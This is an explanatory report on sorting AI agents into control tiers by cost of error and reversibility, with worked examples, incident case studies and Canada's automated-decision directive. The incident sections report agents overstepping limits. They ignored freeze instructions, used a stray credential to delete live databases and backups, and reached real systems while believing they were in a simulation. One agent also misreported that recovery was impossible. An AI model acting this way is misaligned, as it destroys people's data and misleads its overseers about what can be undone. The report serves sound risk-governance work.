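# Tiering AI agents by reversibility and cost of error

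## What it means to sort AI agents by the consequences of error

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses its own steps and acts through tools such as email, databases or payment systems. For example, a system that looks up a shop order, judges the refund claim and sends the money is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains the refund policy is not. Large organisations now run many agents, and few have the staff to check them all closely. One answer is to sort them into tiers. A tier is a class of agents, or of single actions, that share the same required controls: who must sign off, what the logs must record, and which actions wait for a person. Under the approach described here, the tier depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to undo, regardless of how complex the agent is. Even a very simple agent gets strict controls if its errors would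 be serious and permanent.

Researchers have not settled on a definition of "agent", and the choice affects which systems get sorted. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, requires four properties instead of adopting a single definition: an agent must work with little supervision, pursue goals that need planning, change things in its environment, and adapt to new kinds of task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is looser and counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. The looser definition is safer for sorting agents by the consequences of error. A bot that can only issue refunds, for example, would fail the Index's adaptability requirement. Excluding it is reasonable for an index of general-purpose products, but a company that used the same test for its own inventory would leave out a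 system that can lose it money.

### More agents than reviewers

Nobody has a firm count of how many agents a typical organisation runs. Salesforce reports an average of 12 from a survey of 1,050 IT leaders. *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), an IBM Institute for Business Value survey of 2,000 technology executives, reports that organisations expect to have an average of 1,661 by 2027, 38% more than now, which implies about 1,200 today. Gartner (2026) forecasts that the average Fortune 500 company will have more than 150,000 by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Different definitions and company sizes probably explain much of the gap between these figures.

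The volume of decisions is a bigger obstacle than the number of agents. The IBM Institute for Business Value estimates that each agent makes hundreds or even thousands of decisions a day, so a large company faces hundreds of thousands daily. Nobody reads that many, and a company that spreads its reviewers evenly gives each decision almost no attention.

Errors also vary in how hard they are to correct. Organisations in the same survey reported an average of 54 incidents in the past year in which an agent did something unintended or harmful and a person had to correct it (IBM, 2026). About 17% of these, or roughly nine per organisation, took more than four hours to contain. Executives reported these figures themselves, and IBM sells AI systems and consulting, but it is believable that only a minority of incidents take that long. Anthropic's data show a similar pattern. In a sample of nearly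 a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent), only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Software work made up almost half of that sample, so the share may well be higher in banking or medicine.

Coverage is the share of agents, actions or expected loss that a control reaches, and these three shares can differ widely. A company that closely reviews only 5% of its agents might cover 90% of its expected loss if it picks the agents with the highest expected losses.

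### Three example agents

Three invented agents make the problem of picking concrete.

- The literature agent uses twenty tools and several sub-agents (helper agents that take on parts of the job) over many steps. It only reads public sources and drafts internal memos.
- The refund agent follows a short fixed procedure and sends customers refunds of up to $500. The company cannot recall the money.
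- The maintenance agent is a coding agent whose credentials let it change or delete the company's live database and its backups.

Complexity means how many steps, tools, models or sub-agents a system involves. The literature agent is the most complex and the refund agent the least. Authority means what an agent has permission to do, such as read, write, send, pay or delete. The literature agent has the least authority. Its worst likely mistake is a false claim in a memo, which a colleague can strike out. Someone might act on the memo before then, but a human decision would still come between the agent's error and its consequences.

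The refund agent can lose far more than the $500 at stake in a single mistake, because a fixed procedure repeats its mistakes. If someone enters the wrong rule and the agent pays 2,000 bad claims overnight, the company loses up to $1 million. An error's blast radius is how many people, records or systems it can reach. For the refund agent, this depends mostly on how long the agent runs before anyone checks it. The maintenance agent could cause widespread damage without repeating a mistake, since a single command could delete every customer record and the backups. Companies have already had failures of roughly this kind.

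Cost of error is the total harm of a wrong action, including the cost of repair and harm to people outside the organisation. The maintenance agent ranks first by this measure, followed by the refund agent and then the literature agent.

### What reversibility consists of

Reversibility is how fully, how quickly and at what cost someone can undo the effects of an action. *POLAR* (2026) recounts that classical planning theory treats an action as reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the starting state. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed "sagas" to handle long database transactions that fail halfway. Each step in a saga comes with a second step that compensates for it. Recent work on AI agents borrows from both ideas.

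*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file is reversible, because deleting it restores the earlier state exactly. Sending an email or booking a ticket is compensable, because the sender can follow up with a correction and the traveller can cancel for a fee. A settled payment is irreversible, as is deleting unique data without a backup.

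*The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists*, a practitioner's post on tianpan.co, classifies the email as irreversible instead, because a correction does not change the fact that people saw the original. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) defines five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), and puts any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4. Zhai and colleagues consider whether the sender can reach an acceptable state afterwards, while the other two sources consider what the reader now knows. Both are sensible readings of "can it be undone", which is a good reason to split reversibility into parts.

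Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for a technical undo, which restores the earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the party on whose authority the agent acts must already be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Even then, an undo can do damage. In their tests on text files, restoring the saved copy erased a colleague's later edits every time there were any. A more careful procedure, which merged the versions, kept the later edits when they were in a different paragraph and left the file alone when the edits overlapped. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created also removed a row someone had added since, and the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. These were small, deliberately chosen cases, so they show that the problem exists but not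 how common it is.

Whether an action can be technically undone depends more on the system around it than on the action itself. As tianpan.co points out, a deleted row is gone unless someone has set the database to hide deleted rows instead of destroying them, so the same command can be harmless at one company and ruinous at another. Interfaces can also mislead users about what can be undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary software through its screens, marks the steps that cannot be rolled back to avoid giving users an "illusion of complete reversibility".

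An agent's error is harder to undo once it affects other people. A company can restore a deleted file without anyone noticing. After sending a mistaken email, it can only send a correction. A leaked medical record is worse, because a follow-up message can't make the recipient forget it.

The harm from a reversible error depends partly on how long the repair takes. If customers can't place orders until a system is restored, a week-long restoration does more harm than a ten-minute one, but a yes-or-no scheme labels both "reversible". Slow repair also leaves more time for people to do new work on top of the error, and the repair may then destroy that work.

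The definition of cost of error includes losses to people outside the company, because a company that counts only its own costs will put errors that harm others in too low a tier. If the refund agent wrongly rejects a valid claim for $500, for example, the company records a gain while the customer bears the whole loss.

Whether an error can be reversed depends partly on whether anyone notices it in time, because most ways to undo an error expire. If a company keeps its backups for 30 days and discovers that an agent has been corrupting addresses for 40, every backup it still holds may contain the corruption. Overpayments can also go unnoticed because customers seldom report them.

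| | Literature agent | Refund agent | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical undo | Rewrite the draft | None; the company can only ask for the money back | Only from a copy outside the agent's reach |
| Effects on people | Few, unless a reader has already acted on the memo | Awkward demands for repayment, or honest customers left unpaid | Lost service, perhaps lost records |
| Repair time | Minutes to hours | Weeks, if ever | Hours, or never |
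| Who pays | The company, in staff time | The company; the customer after a wrong refusal | The company and its customers |
| Noticed in time? | Usually, if someone checks the memo | Often not | Deletion at once, slow corruption late |

Filling in such a table takes judgment. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents use, and Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI assistance. Of Sufi's 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft label and 67 were stricter. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could make the repair. Sufi was the only reviewer and also a coauthor, so the match rate is weak evidence of accuracy. But it suggests that two careful people with the same definitions could put the same tool in different tiers.

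### Probability times remaining harm

The basic reasoning behind tiers fits in one formula:

$$\text{expected loss} = p \times H$$

Here $p$ is the probability of an error and $H$ is the harm left after repair, including the cost of repair. That is, $H = D - U + R$, where $D$ is the harm without repair, $U$ is the harm that repair removes, and $R$ is the cost of repair. Suppose losing the database would do $5 million of damage, and restoring it from a backup costs $50,000 and removes $4.9 million of the damage. Then $H$ is $150,000. If the agent can also delete the backup, $H$ is the full $5 million, and the expected loss is more than thirty times higher even though the probability of an error is the same.

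Complexity belongs mainly in $p$. If each step goes wrong independently with probability $q$, and nothing catches the error along the way, the chance of at least one error in $n$ steps is $1 - (1 - q)^n$. With $q$ at 1%, a three-step procedure fails about 3% of the time and a forty-step procedure about 33% of the time. So complexity is far from irrelevant. Some invented figures show how it trades off against harm:

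| | Chance of the error | Harm after repair | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature agent, 40 steps | 33% | $60 of a colleague's time | about $20 |
| Refund agent, 3 steps | 3% | $500 | $15 |
| Maintenance agent, loss of database and backups | 1 in 10,000 | $5 million | $500 |

The literature agent and the refund agent have about the same expected loss per task, but the refund agent handles far more tasks. Ten memos a day carry an expected loss of $200, while 1,000 refunds a day carry $15,000. The refund agent's daily expected loss even exceeds the maintenance agent's if the latter does only 20 tasks a day, for $10,000. This shows a limit of the formula, because many small losses and a single catastrophe can produce the same average. A company can budget for bad refunds but may not survive the loss of its database, so it has reason to put the maintenance agent in the top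 tier whatever the averages are.

Complexity also affects $H$ to some extent. An error early in a long chain can affect many later steps before anyone notices it. People also supervise complex work less. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. With less supervision, people may discover an error later, when less of the damage may be repairable.

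Still, there are two good reasons to sort mainly by $H$. One is that better models do not lower it. A more capable model may lower $p$, but as Zhai and colleagues put it, "a better planner cannot unsend an email that has already been delivered". They present this as a proved proposition, though the proof follows almost immediately from how they define the classes, so the result depends on those definitions. Even so, it seems right that an organisation has to change the tools to reduce the harm that remains, for example by adding a way to cancel or by moving the irreversible step to the end of the job.

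The other reason is that $H$ is easier to know beforehand. Estimating the rate of a one-in-10,000 failure takes a great many trials, whereas a list of an agent's tools and permissions is available before it runs. From such a list, Zhai and colleagues propose calculating a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that either change nothing or have an exact undo. But this ratio would be a bad way to assign tiers. It gives 0.67 to a refund agent with two lookup tools and one payment tool, and a safer-looking 0.9 to a maintenance agent with thirty tools, three of which can destroy the database.

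The ratio fails because it leaves out how bad the irreversible actions are. Waghmare and Sufi state that reversibility does not replace severity. Their default policy puts a refund that the company cannot recall in R3 or R4, so a person must approve each one or the agent may not send any on its own. It also puts an email thanking a customer for an order in R4, although a mistake in it would probably do little harm. A workable tier has to account for both how much harm an error causes and how much of that harm remains.

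### Older versions of the same idea

Companies have long handled human error this way. A new buyer may spend up to $1,000 without asking but needs a manager's approval for anything larger. This limits the harm from a bad purchase without improving the buyer's judgment, and the manager doesn't have to approve every small order. Mandates and checkpoints apply the same kinds of limits and approvals to agents. A mandate is the written authorization that states an agent's purpose, limits, owner, checkpoints and conditions for review. A checkpoint is a point at which an action waits for approval by a person or an automatic rule. Waghmare and Sufi allow something very close to a spending limit for compensable actions, which an agent may take without asking if they fit within a "pre-approved budget".

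Engineers have a more formal version in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a plant when pressure rises too high. The commission's slides, IEC (2022), define risk as the frequency of a harmful event combined with the severity of its consequence. Engineers use that assessment to set a safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, which determines how reliable the protective system must be. In a chart reproduced by Engineers Ireland, the engineer finds the level by rating the consequence (from minor injury to many dead), how often people are exposed, whether they could still avoid the harm once things start to go wrong, and how likely the event is. The chart does not include the number of parts in the machine, although that may well affect the likelihood. Rating whether people could avoid the harm is similar to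 rating whether they would notice an error in time.

The version best known in business comes from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. In his 2015 letter to shareholders, quoted by NDTV, he describes Type 1 decisions as "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible". These are one-way doors and call for slow deliberation. Type 2 decisions are two-way doors, and individuals or small groups should make them quickly. Bezos worried mainly that organisations become too cautious as they grow, because they tend to use the slow Type 1 process for everything. His list of the results begins with slowness and "unthoughtful risk aversion", in the passage reprinted in Old School Value's *Jeff Bezos Letter Better than Warren Buffett's?*.

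A one-way door is a decision that is both important and permanent, and in Amazon's more recent wording a two-way door is one that people can walk back through with "few (if any) ramifications". Neither term covers a decision that is permanent but small, such as each $500 refund, or one that is reversible but very disruptive, such as taking a hospital's booking system offline for an afternoon.

### Why autonomy is a different scale

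Many people's first instinct is to rank agents by autonomy, meaning how far an agent acts without a person directing or approving its steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and co-authors, gives the clearest such scale, with five levels named after the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work. At level 3 the agent takes the lead and the user is a consultant, who gives advice and preferences when the agent asks. At level 4 the user is an approver, who signs off on particular steps, and at level 5 an observer, who watches.

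The literature agent is probably at level 4 or 5, since it works through its many steps alone and hands over a memo. The refund agent is at level 5 if nobody approves its payments. An engineer may well steer the maintenance agent closely, which would put it at level 2 or 3, the lowest of the three, even though it could destroy the company's records.

Feng and co-authors would not be troubled by that, because their levels do not measure danger. They separate autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends heavily on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised, with high autonomy and low agency. Anthropic's figures show the same separation in practice. Anthropic had its model Claude score tool calls from 1 to 10 for both risk and autonomy and then grouped similar actions. Moving reactive chemicals around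 a laboratory averaged 4.8 for risk and only 2.9 for autonomy, while routine checks on the health of computer systems averaged 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. (The scores are a model's estimates from single calls, and some of the actions may have been simulations.)

Autonomy affects expected loss. A person who approves each payment will catch some of the bad ones, which lowers $p$, and a person watching may notice an error in time to repair it. But the organisation also chooses the level of autonomy, which Feng and co-authors treat as a design decision. They base that level on the consequences of error, recommending level 1 for high-stakes work where an unsupervised agent's mistakes would be costly. If the tier depended on autonomy instead, a company could add an approval step to the maintenance agent, move the agent to a lower tier because of it, and then cite the lower tier as grounds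 for dropping the step. Engineers working under IEC 61508 avoid this circularity by first rating the hazard as if the safety system were not there.

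## Incidents that turned on whether damage could be undone

To rate an agent's hazard before adding controls, an organisation has to know what the agent can do and what people could undo. In three incidents involving coding agents between July 2025 and April 2026, people were wrong about one or both.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app for SaaStr on Replit, a platform where people build and run software by telling an AI agent what they want. The agent could write the app's code and change its database. Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent was supposed to change nothing, and according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. It then ran commands that deleted the database, which held 1,206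 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles.

The instructions were clear, but nothing enforced them. Replit used a single database for both development and live data, so any command the agent ran while building the app could affect real records. SaaStr admits it had never considered this possibility.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback would not work because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin recovered the data manually, as Fortune (2025) reports, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company had backups and a "one-click restore". Replit (2025) had announced a "time travel" feature for project history in May, two months before the deletion. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's quick-start guide also told users a rollback would reverse database changes. SaaStr blames the false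 answer partly on the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation. SaaStr does not say how long the recovery took.

The Stack also doubts that a hastily built test project should be called "production", the usual word for a live system. If that's right, the harm left after repair was mostly lost time and alarm. The harm was that small only because Lemkin eventually checked the agent's claim.

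Within days Masad announced separate development and live databases, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making any. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent can now read a copy of the live data but can't modify the live data itself. It can still prepare a destructive change in the development database. When the owner publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies changes in that database's structure to the live one, and these can include deleted tables and columns. Replit flags the changes that could remove data and waits for the owner to approve them.

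### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tests changes before they go live. The company's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account of what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud provider Railway. It used an access token that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave full authority over PocketOS's account. A single command deleted the live database and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds.

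The next morning, customers arrived to pick up cars from firms that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest.

The deleted database could be restored because Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the restoration took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in contact with Crane. That was about two days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. By then PocketOS had customers working from the old backup,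 so it presumably had to reconcile two versions of its records.

Measuring only the restore would give a repair time of half an hour, but the rental firms went without their records for most of a weekend. PocketOS couldn't have restored its data alone, so it had no technical undo in Waghmare and Sufi's sense, even though it got the data back.

Other customers can't count on the same rescue. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked for help after an accidental deletion inside a live database. One reply said Railway could do nothing without backups. Another called it a completely different scenario, without the safeguards of the PocketOS case. Emptying a database can leave a company without its data, just as deleting a volume can, but the safeguards probably didn't apply here because they protect against losing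 a volume, and this command left the volume in place.

Railway engineer Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to cancel before the deletion took effect. Volume deletions requested through Railway's API (the interface for software) took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions and now also delays the deletion of backups.

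Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. According to Abdelwahab, customers could restrict a token to one project, but Railway's setup process did not make that option obvious, and the easiest path gave them a token with too much access. Both agree that the token in this incident could delete live data.

### Amazon Web Services, December 2025

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system in mid-December. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service was down for 13 hours. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* covers both the report and Amazon's reply.

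Amazon confirms the interruption but disputes its cause and importance. In its public statement, Amazon attributes it to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use). The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. The Decoder reports that Amazon told the *Financial Times* the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

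In its statement, Amazon does not say how long the interruption lasted or how engineers restored the service. Neither side mentions lost data, so the harm was probably just downtime. Deleting and recreating an environment is often a sensible way to repair a test system, since nobody depends on it in the meantime, but customers of a live service have to wait for the rebuild. Amazon says it has added numerous safeguards and names one, mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

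The dispute over blame matters less for assigning tiers than for estimating the probability of an error. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same interruption with that role. This implies that the role limits the damage, which is a good reason to sort agents by their permissions. On the probability of an error, Amazon told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, while a senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". A single incident could not settle whether mistakes are more common with AI tools, and Amazon has an interest in the answer because it sells Kiro to customers.

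### A simulation with a real internet connection

Lemkin misjudged what the agent's environment was connected to, and tests at Anthropic went wrong for a similar reason. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models reached real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

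As is normal for such exercises, these ran without some of the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products. The low tier was justified only if the simulation was sealed, so that the worst outcome would be a spoiled exercise that a reset could fix. But the connection was open, and one model downloaded real users' data and deleted real records. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

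The models did not reliably catch the mistake. One tested whether its surroundings were real, wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet, and stopped only when it realised it was wrong. Another recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. A third, Claude Mythos 5, kept stating that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence to the contrary.

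In July, Anthropic explained the incidents by saying that the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. It now considers that explanation too strong because it was based on what the models said they believed. The same caution applies to the "confession" that Crane published, in which the Cursor agent explained why it had deleted the database, because a model's later answer to an accusing question is weak evidence of what caused its action.

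### Which tier each agent would have had

The placements below are how someone might have sorted the three coding agents into low, middle and high tiers the day before each incident. They are judgments, because none of the companies has published such a ranking.

| | Tier by complexity | Worst known action within reach | Tier by worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent at SaaStr | High: days of work on a whole app | Delete the live database | High, or middle if the owner knows how to restore it |
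| Cursor at PocketOS | Low or middle: one agent on a routine task | Delete the live database and the backups stored with it | High |
| Kiro at AWS | Middle: one agent changing one system | Delete the environment of a live service | Middle or high, depending on what else the role allowed |

Ranking by complexity might have put the Replit agent in the right tier, but only by luck. Separating the databases didn't make the agent any simpler, so it would have stayed in the high tier even after it lost the power to delete live data directly. The ranking fails more clearly in the PocketOS case, where a single coding agent on a routine task would rank below the literature agent. Reviewers would be checking memos instead of the coding agent's work, even though the coding agent could reach every customer's bookings.

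Ranking by the worst permitted action works better, but only if someone knows what the agent's permissions are, and at PocketOS nobody did. A list of what the company meant the agent to use would probably have mentioned only the staging environment. Even a reviewer who found the token might have noted that it was for managing domains and not checked what else it could do. The ranking therefore has to cover every credential the agent can reach, including those in stray files, and be based on what each one can actually do. At AWS, too, the permissions were broader than anyone expected.

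Coding agents often run on engineers' own machines, which tend to hold many credentials, so a strict reviewer might put nearly all of these agents in the top tier. The tier would then not help anyone decide which agents to review first. The best remedy is usually to reduce what the agent can reach. If PocketOS had deleted the stray token or replaced it with one with narrower permissions, the agent would have deserved a lower tier.

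The companies' fixes affect the tier in different ways. Replit's ban on changing live data removes the worst action. Railway's 48-hour delay leaves the action available but reduces the harm that remains after repair. Peer review at AWS mainly lowers the probability of an error, since a second engineer may spot a bad plan, but it wouldn't alone justify a lower tier under this ranking because the role could do as much damage as before.

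Written instructions are an even weaker reason to put an agent in a lower tier. The agents at SaaStr and PocketOS both had explicit rules against what they did. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advisory, and that the systems around it have to enforce the limits. Crane's proposals include requiring a confirmation that the agent can't complete by itself, such as one by text message, for each destructive action.

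### The same command with different consequences

In the PocketOS case, whether the customer could undo the deletion depended on which door the request came through. tianpan.co proposes four tiers of undo:

- Tier 0: the undo is complete, instant and free.
- Tier 1: a second action can compensate for the first, at some cost and with some risk of failing.
- Tier 2: nobody can undo the action, and other people have seen it.
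- Tier 3: nobody can undo the action, and the damage compounds, as when someone deletes the only copy of live data.

Before Railway changed its API, deleting a volume from the dashboard belonged in tier 0 or 1, since the customer had two days to cancel. The same deletion through the API looked like tier 3 to any customer who didn't know about the disaster backups. When Railway extended the delay to API deletions, they became safer for all of its customers without any change to their agents. A provider could also weaken its safeguards, so a tier that depends on them needs review whenever they change.

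Customers can change reversibility through ordinary settings. Replit's *Data recovery* says that owners can, by default, restore a live database to any second of the past seven days. They can shorten this window to six hours or switch the feature off, and some plans allow 28 days. A longer window uses more storage, which customers pay for, so someone trying to cut the storage bill could make a week-old error permanent without realising it.

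A restore can also erase work done after the chosen point, as in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. Replit warns that after a restore, owners can go further back but not forward, so an owner who picks a point several hours too early loses the orders from those hours.

The maintenance agent shows how much a time limit can matter. Losing its company's database would cost $5 million without a backup and $150,000 with one. Suppose the company delays all deletions, including those of backups, by 48 hours, and there is a 5% chance that nobody notices in time. The average harm from a deletion is then 0.95 × $150,000 + 0.05 × $5 million, or $392,500. Almost two thirds of that comes from the 5% of cases in which the company misses the deadline. Someone would almost certainly notice a missing booking system within two days, but might not notice a missing archive that the accountants open once a quarter.

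The Cursor agent and Crane each underestimated, then overestimated, how permanent the damage would be. If its own account is right, the agent guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. Afterwards it called the deletion "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", as Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*. PocketOS had relied on backups stored on the same volume as the data, although Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes them. When Railway's interface then showed those backups as unavailable, Crane reported three months of reservations as gone.

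Incident reports can still describe damage as permanent after it has been undone. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry with AI-generated text, records "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. Counting this entry as irreversible harm would inflate an estimate of how often agents cause such harm.

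Someone who wrongly believes that data is gone may stop looking for it. SaaStr reports that the agent's false claim nearly prevented the recovery, and under Replit's current default, a user who believed such a claim for more than a week would no longer be able to recover the data. The opposite mistake, believing that data is safe when it isn't, may lead someone to let an agent destroy it. This is usually worse, so a company should probably not lower an agent's tier because of a backup until somebody has restored data from it. That test should time the whole process, including reaching anyone at the supplier whose help is needed.

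Official instructions don't always make clear what can be undone, either. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says that a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default, while *Data recovery* lists the development database among the things a rollback restores. One page may be out of date. Both make clear that this kind of rollback does not restore the live database, but a user who had read only the quick-start guide of July 2025 might well expect it to.

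### What case reports leave out

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these incidents without knowing how many agents had similar permissions and how many tasks they finished without deleting anything. Companies have little reason to publish those numbers, and the press rarely covers runs in which nothing goes wrong. The maintenance agent's 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying its database is an invented figure, and these reports don't help replace it with a real one.

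Public cases probably also leave out many failures. In *Poll*, the software engineer Sutter reports regularly hearing from companies whose agents unexpectedly deleted live data or caused outages. These second-hand reports come from people who chose to speak up, so they suggest that the famous cases are not the only ones but don't show how common such failures are.

The cases are also a biased test of whether complexity matters, because deleted databases attract attention, especially when the agent apologises afterwards. If the literature agent put a false claim in a memo and a manager made a poor decision as a result, the public would probably never hear about it, and the company might not trace the decision back to the agent. The same is true of a refund agent that overpays a few customers each day. Complex agents could be causing a lot of unreported damage like this, and a collection of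 publicised deletions would not show it.

A company can get better evidence from its own logs. It could count the runs in which an agent was able to delete live data, and the runs in which the agent tried to do so without authorization. The second count should include attempts that a permission check blocked, because they let the company measure the agent's error rate without losing any data.

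## Canada's four impact levels for automated government decisions

Since 2019, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to assign each automated system one of four impact levels, which determine the controls it needs. The directive predates today's AI agents, but the idea is similar because its definitions of the levels depend heavily on whether people can undo the effects of a decision. However, departments assign the level with a scored questionnaire, and reversibility seems to count for very little in the score.

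### Whom the directive binds

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (April 2023 version) covers any system that makes an "administrative decision" or a related assessment about a client. An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Secretariat's slides for the *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) give examples such as deciding who qualifies for a benefit, who may enter Canada and which drugs may go on sale. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that sets rules for the civil service, issues the directive, and the Secretariat, its administrative arm, maintains the text and oversees compliance.

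The directive covers even simple systems that don't use AI. It applies to a short list of if-then rules that rejects benefit claims, and to a program that only gives an official a score or a recommendation. Systems in test environments are exempt. A draft revision in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) clarifies that this exemption doesn't cover a trial version whose outputs affect real clients.

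The directive binds federal institutions, not provinces or companies. The 2023 version exempted seven offices that report to Parliament, including those of the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. In 2024, the Secretariat proposed ending that exemption.

### What each level means and requires

In the 2023 version, Level I decisions have little to no impact, and their effects are often "reversible and brief". Level II decisions have moderate impacts that are likely reversible and short-term. Level III decisions have high, ongoing impacts that can be difficult to reverse. Level IV decisions have very high impacts that are often "irreversible and perpetual". The impacts include those on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on ecosystems.

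Each definition ties severity to permanence, so none fits a harm that is permanent but modest, such as wrongly refusing a permit for a one-day street fair. Bezos's distinction between one-way and two-way doors has the same gap.

The 2024 draft keeps most of this wording, including "irreversible and perpetual" for Level IV. It adds two grounds for each level: the context in which the system operates and the sensitivity of its data. The government amended the directive on June 24, 2025, after consulting on the draft, and the adopted wording may differ in places.

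The table shows the main duties as they stood from April 2023 until that amendment.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published documentation on how the system works | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | A general one, published | One to each client after a refusal (but see below) | One to each client after a refusal | Same as Level III |
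| Staff training | None | Documentation only | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top civil servant | Treasury Board |

The Secretariat's documents conflict about which impact levels the individual explanation applies to. The layout of the 2024 draft puts it at Levels II to IV, while the slides for the same review label it "Level 3, 4".

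For peer review, outside experts, such as university researchers or specialist contractors, examine the system before launch, and the department publishes their review or a summary. Guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) confirms that one expert is enough at both Level II and Level III. The largest increase in requirements is therefore from Level II to Level III, where a person must make the final decisions. This could cancel much of the benefit for a department that automated its work to save staff time.

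The draft would raise the minimum requirements. Clients would receive notice at every level, staff would get at least basic training, and an assistant deputy minister (the senior official in charge of the programme) would have to approve even a Level I system. The draft would also remove the option of publishing a system's specifications in a scientific journal instead of commissioning a review, because journal referees are unlikely to examine the technical and ethical questions as broadly.

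### How the questionnaire assigns a level

Departments determine the impact level with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, grouped into six areas, and 41 about measures to manage that risk. They complete it at the start of design and again before launch, and publish the final result.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
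|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 100% |

The sum of these points is the raw impact score. The mitigation questions are scored separately, out of 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of those points, or 62, deducts 15% from its raw score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

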